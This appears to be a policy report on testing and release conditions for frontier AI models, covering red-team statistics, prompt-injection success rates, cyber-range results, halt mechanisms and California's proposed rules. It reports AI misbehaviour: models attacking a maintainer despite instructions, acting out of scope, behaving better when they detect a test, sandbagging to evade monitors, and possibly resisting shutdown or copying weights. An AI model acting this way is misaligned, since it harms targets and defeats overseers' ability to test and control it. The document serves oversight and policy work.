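Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, examined a related weakness in GPT-6 Astra, its vulnerability to indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. Gray Swan tried 1,810 known attacks on a version of Astra with its safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

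This is a clear improvement, but most real attackers can try more than 15 times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model was vulnerable in a few situations and immune in the rest, extra attempts would barely help the attacker. A developer should therefore publish the success rate for several numbers of attempts, including very large ones. OpenAI takes a similar approach in its jailbreak tests, where the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

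### One success and no success

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

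GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence that it has a high success rate on the range. If its true rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. Even one success would have been enough to prove that the model could break into a network where nobody had planted a way in, but only under the conditions of the test, which favoured the model. A set-up error put it further inside the network than AISI intended, and no human defenders were watching. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

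GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much weaker evidence, because they show only that it did not solve the range with the tools and computing budget AISI gave it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI warned that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Testers who find nothing have to argue that their search was good enough, rather than just show the developer a flaw.

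None of the results in this table stopped a release:

| Test | Version | Safeguards | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2026 | Final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version | Unclear beyond the "railfree" label | METR's conclusion gave OpenAI no reason to delay |
| AISI, July 2026 | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and five others | Cyber classifiers off | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already in use |
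| Souly and colleagues, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra before release | Cyber classifiers off | Went ahead with classifiers on |
| Gray Swan, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | On | Went ahead |
| AISI's Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and GPT-6 Astra | Cyber safeguards off | Both models were on sale before AISI published |

OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. Outside findings may have influenced those safeguards, but OpenAI's response does not show whether they did.

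### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model fail, and it never does. Let *p* be the chance of failure in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

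The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. The rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar uses.

For other numbers of trials, dividing three by the number gives nearly the same answer as the full formula:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Possible failures in a million similar uses |
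|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 95,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 3 million | About one in a million | About 1 |

The last row would be too expensive to test for long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and three million would cost about $500 million. Short questions to a chatbot are far cheaper, so testers can rule out much lower failure rates for chat than for agents that work for hours.

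### Why real use is not a random sample

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that later uses resemble them. An attacker breaks both assumptions. Suppose one phrasing in a thousand defeats a safeguard. Testers who try 300 phrasings at random will miss it 74% of the time. An attacker who finds it, or reads about it on a forum, can use it in every request, and the safeguard will fail every time. He can also publish it, and it will probably work on every copy of the model because they all have the same weights.

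Trials can also be less independent than they look. If the 300 trials were 60 scenarios run five times each, and each scenario gave the same result every time, the testers would have only 60 independent results. The highest plausible failure rate would then be about 5%, not 1%. In AISI's July test, the runs affected one another because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

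Ordinary users can also change the failure rate by giving different instructions. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had most often gone out of scope and added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Out-of-scope attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). A test with carefully written instructions could therefore make the model look several times safer than it would be with a customer who wrote them carelessly.

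Testers can reduce these problems by using many different scenarios and counting them separately from repeated runs. They should also let skilled people adapt their attacks to the model's replies, and report the hours spent. Even with these measures, an attacker's behaviour is not a random sample. If no expert has succeeded after 500 hours, the result is best read as a rough estimate of the effort an attack would take, not as a failure rate.

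### Too little time

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of its Mythos Preview model before staff could use it widely as an agent, but long tasks on a live network are hard to test in a day. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while the company was monitoring internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

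The time limit on a test can change its result. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of the model's successes as failures. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears.

A regulator could set a minimum testing period, and testers could keep raising the time and computing limits until the results stop improving. This would delay releases, and some behaviour would still take months to appear. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore recommends releasing a model in stages, monitoring it in use and requiring periodic reauthorisation. This approach works well for problems that develop slowly, but is less suitable for a danger that could cause a disaster the first time it appears.

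### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the human operators, despite measures to prevent this.

A model can look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation and gave several models the chance to continue the attack. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did, but its reasoning contained more signs that it suspected its behaviour was being tested. The researchers think this may explain part of its improvement over earlier Anthropic models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to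 trust the results.

A model can also behave worse because it believes that nobody real will be hurt. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer it was attacking was a simulated character. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's record of its earlier work, each suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, the model increasingly said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model's mistaken belief that the target was simulated therefore cannot fully explain the attack.

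This gives a regulator a reason to treat good and bad behaviour in tests differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even when the model says it knows the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to hide them.

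The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues let the model running the simulation go back and correct its own mistakes when the tested model noticed them. OpenAI used records of more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its staff to simulate how Astra would have handled them, and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks taken from real work should be harder to recognise as tests, but they include few of the rare situations that worry red-teamers most.

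Testers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this method may be getting less reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra could also perform badly on purpose without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Monitoring a model's actions after release does not depend on its written reasoning, but it can only find misbehaviour that has already begun.

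### Updates and new tools

A test result applies to the version the testers had. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version. According to AISI, the newer version was better at hacking and was the first model to complete both of the cyber ranges the institute had at the time. A regulator that had relied on the earlier result would have underestimated the newer version's hacking ability.

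One remedy is to tie approval to one version and repeat a standard set of tests whenever the developer changes the model. A full red-team exercise after every small update would be too slow, so the standard set should include every attack that has worked before. If the new version scored much higher on any dangerous ability, the testers would run another full exercise.

New tools can change how dangerous a model is even if its weights stay the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and on 29 September it added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Tests of an agent that stops when it finishes a task provide little evidence about one that keeps running, can accumulate passwords and may read messages from strangers all day.

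The product around a model can also have flaws. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, which could use websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found and at first thought harmless. CAISI then combined them with an attack on the AI and could take control of a user's session about half the time. Testing the software and the model separately might have missed this attack. Outsiders should therefore test the complete product before release, and again when the developer adds a tool that lets the product act in a new way or run for longer.

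### What a release decision may rest on

A serious flaw that testers can reproduce is a sound reason to delay a release until the developer has fixed it and the testers have tried new variations of the attack. The regulator doesn't need to know how common the flaw is, since an attacker can look for it deliberately. A flaw found only with the safeguards off should lead to a test with them on, because the release then depends on whether they hold. In Astra's case, AISI's 29.2% result was a strong reason for an equally thorough outside test of the classifiers and monitoring that OpenAI was relying on.

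A clean result can support a release only within limits. It has to specify which version, tools, safeguards and kinds of use the testers covered, how long they tried and how skilled they were. After 300 clean trials, a release limited to 1,000 similar uses could still produce about ten failures. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the harm, since ten failures would be tolerable if they were rude answers but not if they were attacks on hospitals.

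For the gravest harms, no practical number of trials without a failure is enough to show that a model is safe. A developer could instead try to show that the model is unable to cause the harm even with its safeguards removed. This argument is stronger because it does not depend on how the model or its users behave, but it can go out of date quickly. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the next two models succeeded in every completed run. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the decision to deploy it has to rest on safeguards that have survived determined attack and on barriers that would contain a failure.

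Monitored use after a limited release can provide far more evidence than testing alone. If a developer recorded 100,000 similar uses without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate would fall to about 0.003%. If its monitoring caught only half of all failures, the figure would be about 0.006%. These estimates would apply to later customers only if they resembled the early ones. Vetted companies are unlikely to attack the model, so even a long record without failures among them would be poor evidence for releasing it to everyone.

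## Making release depend on both

A release condition is a requirement a developer must meet before deploying a model. Anyone who writes one has to decide which models it covers, what evidence the developer must produce, who judges the evidence and by when, and what happens if the evidence falls short. If falling short has no consequence, the developer can release the model anyway.

### Testing, publishing and refusing

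A law can require tests without giving anyone the power to act on the results. A duty to test requires the developer to let outsiders examine its model, but the developer may release it whatever they find. A duty to publish also requires the developer to tell the public or a regulator what they found. Someone other than the developer can keep the model off the market only if the law gives them the power to refuse release.

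AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI put the worrying result in the system card, which is roughly what duties to test and publish would have required. OpenAI then released the model. A regulator with the power to refuse release could have insisted on an outside test of the classifiers first.

California's SB 1047 took a middle course. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but they would have judged that risk themselves, without needing an official's approval. The Attorney General could have sued over a bad decision, though probably only after the release, because officials would rarely have known enough beforehand. By contrast, a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

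The evidence for the two safeguards would be a red-team report on the version to be released and the results of a recent halt drill. Both go out of date, so the condition must also specify when the developer has to replace them.

### The case for requiring both

Testing before release lowers the chance that a dangerous model reaches users. Some dangerous models will pass the tests, and halting them limits the harm they do. Testing cannot stop a model that is already in use, and using a halt mechanism requires knowing which model to stop, so supporters argue that neither measure can replace the other.

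A simple formula shows what this argument assumes. Suppose that *D* of the models that developers want to release are dangerous, and that testers miss a share *m* of them. A dangerous model does harm *H* if nobody halts it, and a smaller harm *e* if someone does. The halt fails in a share *f* of cases. The expected harm is then

*D* × *m* × [*f* × *H* + (1 − *f*) × *e*]

The table uses illustrative figures. It assumes that 10 of 100 models are dangerous and that each would do $10 billion of harm, or $2 billion if halted. Testers miss 40% of the dangerous models, and the halt fails 30% of the time unless the table states otherwise.

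| Arrangement | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | $100 billion |
| Testing alone | $40 billion |
| Testing alone, but developers release half of the dangerous models that testers catch | $70 billion |
| Halt alone | $44 billion |
| Both safeguards | $17.6 billion |
| Both, but the halt fails for 70% of the dangerous models that testers miss | $30.4 billion |

Testing loses half its value if developers release half of the models that fail. This is the main reason to give someone the power to refuse release when a model fails.

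The halt is useful only if it comes before most of the harm. A model that explains to a terrorist how to make a pathogen may do all its damage in one conversation, and stopping it the next day would not help. For dangers of that kind, *e* is almost as large as *H*, and nearly all the protection has to come from testing and safeguards. A halt helps much more against an agent that breaks into one network after another for weeks.

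The two safeguards may also fail together. A model that recognises a test and hides its abilities might also deceive the people monitoring it after release and resist a shutdown. In the table's last row, adding a halt to testing reduces the expected harm by about a quarter, compared with more than half if the failures are unrelated. Red-teaming the halt should make joint failures less likely, because testers would look for ways a hostile model could prevent its shutdown.

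Critics could add that a switch encourages developers to take more risks. In this example, testing plus a halt would do worse than testing alone only if the number of dangerous models put forward rose from 10 to more than about 23. That threshold would be lower if the halt was unreliable, so a developer that relaxed its tests because it had an unproven switch could easily make matters worse.

The argument also depends on someone noticing the danger and deciding to act, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the Hugging Face attack. Release should therefore require monitoring and a rule for when to halt, as well as the switch.

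### California's report of November 2026

California's Government Operations Agency published the report Newsom had ordered, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November 2026. The report's plan combines outside testing with a tested halt mechanism, and it would give the state new powers over developers that fail to provide either.

The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, whereas each company now writes its own. Independent verification organizations would turn the standards into test procedures, according to UA.News, and assess each large developer continuously. The state would license these organizations and, CalMatters reports, could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise.

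Each company would also need a tested plan for shutting down its models, with a verifier to check it. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to red-team the ways a shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting, the model copying its weights elsewhere, or an outsider gaining access to the controls. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, supports the California plan and is urging people to help make it law.

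According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the shutdown plans would cover stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to a model, in coordination with cloud providers. Developers could do all of this with the chips they have now.

#### Emergency orders

The developer would be primarily responsible for containing a dangerous model. If the developer could not or would not act, state officials could order an immediate halt. UA.News reports that the officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The developer would have to obey the order while challenging it, but could ask a court for a temporary injunction.

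Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the immediate danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. These limits resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the developer could seek an injunction against even a short halt.

The plan would shorten the deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, to give officials earlier warning. Al Bayan reports a 24-hour deadline where a catastrophe is imminent. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that current law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which can leave out an attack that only steals data.

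#### Proof of compliance

California's plan would put the burden of proof on the company. According to Wiblin, a developer that could not show that it met the standards might have to satisfy a court before developing its models further. This strong penalty would apply even to a model still in training, but the plan would not require a licence before each release. A company could normally go ahead until a verifier, an official or a judge found a reason to stop it.

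That arrangement would cause less delay than approving every model, but it would depend on verifiers finding problems early and on the state acting quickly. If a verifier reported a serious flaw the day before a release, officials might have to choose between an emergency order, which requires an imminent threat, and a slower court case. A power to postpone a release for a few weeks would work better in this case.

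The plan would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human input. Companies would report every quarter the share of their computing power used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. A cap would partly halt internal work that might never lead to a release. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report and named shutdown authority, standards, verification and incident reporting, but Wiblin points out that he did not mention the cap.

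### SB 813, AB 1405 and the calendar

California has already passed two laws on who may check AI systems. SB 813 sets up the framework for approving independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence and integrity. The report recommends going beyond regulating these organizations and auditors by also requiring frontier developers to use them.

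Verifiers and auditors may not be ready in time. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations, and Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for key work on the auditor registry. SB 813 sets a general deadline of 1 January 2028 for the agency's work. A verifier would submit its first annual report at least a year after the state approved it, so even if the state approved one on 1 May 2027, the report would not be due before May 2028.

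A new law could take effect earlier than that. Wiblin explains that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would start in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. If the session ended on 31 January 2027, the law would start in early May, when the state would only just have published its criteria for verifiers. Lawmakers would have to accept temporary evaluators, such as those already working inside the companies, or let the verifier requirement take effect later than the rest of the law.

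Legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December, so the plan was still a set of recommendations at the start of that month. Wiblin expects companies that sue to argue that the law restricts free speech, regulates conduct outside California or lets the state halt a model without due process. The due process argument would be strongest against the emergency orders, which is a good reason to provide a quick hearing and a clear end to each halt.

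### What is binding elsewhere

California's current frontier AI law, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill called it "very light-touch" compared with SB 1047. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing it, but it doesn't have to involve any.

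CalMatters describes the laws in Illinois and New York as similar. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text closer to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

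The European Union has the strongest rule on outside testing. Its AI Act places extra duties on models that pose a systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses one. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Its signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. They also promise not to release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

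The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and can require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under the Code, a developer's full report on a model is normally due only by the model's release, so the Commission may often be ordering the withdrawal of a model that people are already using. Its order would also apply only to the European market.

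Federal testing in the United States is voluntary, and CAISI cannot refuse a release. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not legally enforceable. As the Associated Press reported, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them.

| Rule | Outside test before release | Duty to be able to halt | Power to stop a release |
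|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, only disclosure of any outside role | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No, after the amendments |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | No specific duty | Yes, within the EU |
| CAISI agreements | If the developer agrees | No | No |
| White House Accord | An auditor, but no set test of each model | No | No |
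| California's report (not law) | Independent testing at every stage | Yes, with outside checks | In an emergency, or through a court |

No rule in force requires both safeguards. Export law, which US officials used against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, sets no standard for developers to meet before release.

Californians have also proposed a ballot measure that would create a commission to oversee frontier AI companies. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, the commission would certify companies each year. It could also approve independent evaluators, issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay the expansion of an AI system's capabilities. The measure would be closer to a release condition than the November report, because the commission could act when notified of a planned expansion instead of waiting for an emergency.

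### Cases that strain the condition

#### Open weights

According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. A condition requiring the developer to be able to stop every copy would therefore ban the release of open-weight frontier models. If the condition covered only copies under the developer's control, as SB 1047's shutdown rule did, a developer could avoid the requirement by publishing the weights.

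A better rule would let developers publish a model's weights only if outsiders had tested the model without its safeguards, fine-tuned it to bring out dangerous abilities and found that it still could not cause catastrophic harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers of open-weight models may need different protections from those that offer access only through their own servers. Stricter testing would preserve the benefits of open models that are not dangerous, including cheap access and independent research. The decision to publish would still rest on a prediction, and nobody could recall the model if that prediction proved wrong.

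#### Internal use

A developer might never release its most dangerous model. A condition on external release would not have applied to the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. California's SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though officials can keep those summaries from the public. This requirement does not oblige developers to have outsiders test a model or to prove that they can stop the model.

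The condition could instead apply when a model first gets access to the internet, to the company's own code or to large numbers of staff. Before then, the model would run only in a sealed environment that someone could shut down immediately. Outside testers would need access to the model earlier, and the developer would have to share information about work it might later abandon. That is a substantial burden, but internal models can do as much harm as released ones.

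#### Minor updates

If every change required a six-week red-team exercise, a developer that updated its model every three weeks would never finish testing one version before the next was ready. SB 53 requires a new public report only for a substantially modified model, which is sensible but leaves the developer to decide what counts as substantial.

Computing power is a poor guide to whether a new version needs a full red-team exercise, because a little fine-tuning or a new tool can make a model more dangerous. The condition could require a full exercise whenever the standard tests find a new dangerous ability or the developer gives the model new kinds of access. Every new version should also go into the inventory used in halt drills, even if it needs no new red-team exercise.

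#### Fine-tuned derivatives

When one company fine-tunes another's model, it may be unclear which company must meet the condition. SB 53 counts the computing power used to train, fine-tune or modify a model, according to Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*. If a company took a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and added 2×10^25 of its own, the total would exceed the 10^26 threshold. But SB 53 applies its additional duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company could turn an existing model into a dangerous one and avoid most of those duties.

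If the original developer runs the derivative on its own servers, it can include the derivative in its halt drills, and red-teamers can try to misuse the developer's fine-tuning service before release. If the developer licenses the weights to another company, it should keep a way to stop the derivative. The licensee should have to meet the full condition for any major new ability it adds, because the original testers could not have examined that ability.

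#### Chips without a built-in halt

A law that accepted only chip-level halts would block every frontier release for years, since the chips in use do not have them. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying what the halt must achieve and leaving the method open. For example, a developer might have to show that it could stop 99% of the copies of its model within 10 minutes and the rest within an hour, and that the data-centre operator could do the same if the developer refused.

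Controls in data centres could meet that standard for a model in known locations. They would protect less well against an operator who sided with the developer, and a chip licence could help in that case. A law could require new data centres to use chips with built-in halts once independent reviewers had tested a working design. Requiring them now would mean relying on a mechanism that nobody has demonstrated, and the requirement still wouldn't cover old chips elsewhere.

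### Delay, scarce testers and competition

Delaying a useful model also delays its benefits. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, and doctors or scientists may lose weeks of help. In the earlier example, testing prevented $60 billion of harm across 100 models, an average of $600 million per model tested. If one model in 100 were dangerous instead of ten, the average would fall to $60 million.

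A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $5.8 billion in six weeks. If a new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, delaying it for six weeks would cost the developer about $580 million, even if it kept selling its existing models. Revenue is only a rough measure of what users lose, but a loss of this size suggests that the harm from delaying every model for a long test could exceed the harm prevented. A quick screening of each model, followed by longer tests of those with dangerous abilities, would be easier to justify. Testers could also start during training, so that less work remained when the final version was ready.

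There may not be enough people to do even this. Wiblin, who wants more outside scrutiny, accepts that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every leading developer in depth. RAND describes outside validation of developers' tests as limited. Mondaq cites an estimate that there will be about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, which implies an average of at least 57 new models a year. If each needed one team for six weeks, seven teams working without a break could just keep up. If each also had two major updates a year, and each update needed another six weeks of testing, it would take about 20 teams.

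Those numbers are small for a profitable industry but large for a field with only a handful of experienced groups. Frontier model developers could pay into a common fund for evaluators, and the state could assign the work.

Large firms would find the condition easier to meet. A yearly compliance cost of $5 million is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 25% for one that earns $20 million. Public money for tests would be a better remedy than exempting small companies. An exemption would help them compete, but they can still build or modify dangerous models. California's report also recommends funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, according to CalMatters. CalCompute could give smaller developers cheaper computing power, although the surcharge would raise the cost of audits.

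Developers could also move, or lose business to foreign rivals that face no such condition. Moving would be difficult in the short term. California says that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, and Wiblin argues that they could not relocate all their researchers in a few months. He adds that the state can, within limits, regulate companies based elsewhere that do business there. A foreign developer that wanted Californian customers would then face the same condition. But one that published its weights abroad would be almost impossible to stop, and a long delay in releasing domestic models could make its model more popular. This is a strong argument for a short test and for international agreement on the most dangerous abilities, but a weaker argument for having no condition.

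### False assurance

A certificate covering both safeguards could give the public the false sense of security that Newsom feared from SB 1047. Customers might give a certified model access to their systems without asking what the testers had tried, and executives might assume the certificate ends their responsibility.

An early version of SB 813 would have made that problem worse by offering certified developers some protection against lawsuits, which would have given developers a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Making developers liable for harm even after they pass the tests would give them a reason to keep looking for flaws. The certificate could also state the limits of the tests and how long it would take to halt every copy of the model, and expire on a fixed date.

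Publishing failures would also help. If a regulator announced only the models that passed, nobody could judge how demanding the tests were. If every model passed, the developers might be excellent or the tests might be too easy. Regulators could tell which by secretly giving evaluators a few models with known flaws and publishing how many the evaluators found.

### When the evaluator is late

A condition with a deadline has to specify what happens if the evaluator has not finished. If the developer may release the model anyway, a late report has the same effect as an approval. If the developer must wait, a slow evaluator can block a safe model indefinitely.

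Late reports would be common if testers had little spare time. Suppose a team takes six weeks to test each model and that requests arrive at random. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average delay:

| Share of the team's time in use | Average wait before testing | Average time until the report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 80% | 12 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 90% | 27 weeks | 33 weeks |

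A team that was busy 80% of the time would finish an average request about five weeks after a 90-day deadline. Several teams sharing a waiting list would do much better, but only if each had the skills to test whichever model came next. A regulator therefore has to pay for some capacity that will often be idle.

Release by default also rewards a developer that causes the delay. The developer could hand over the final version late, leave out a tool or take two weeks to answer a question. The clock should therefore start only when the evaluators confirm that they have everything they need, and pause whenever the developer fails to provide something. The EU's exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator needs similar care, because signatories still judge the risk themselves, although they must search early and take the missing test into account.

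Refusal by default creates the opposite incentive. An official who disliked a company could hold back its model by doing nothing, and an evaluator who feared blame for an accident might always ask for more time. The regulator should have to explain any extension in writing, limit its length and let the developer appeal to a court. If the evaluator was at fault for the delay, the state could assign a second team.

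A tested halt mechanism could let the regulator allow a small release when the red-team report is late. If early results showed no serious danger and the developer had recently passed a halt drill, vetted customers could use the model on the developer's own servers. The permission would expire after, say, 30 days unless the evaluators finished their work. Customers would get some benefit from the model, and the developer could withdraw it if the final report was bad.

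This compromise would not be safe for a model that could cause a catastrophe in one conversation, because a halt would come too late. It also could not apply to publishing weights, which nobody can reverse. In both cases the model should stay unreleased until the evaluators have finished, even if the delay is their fault.
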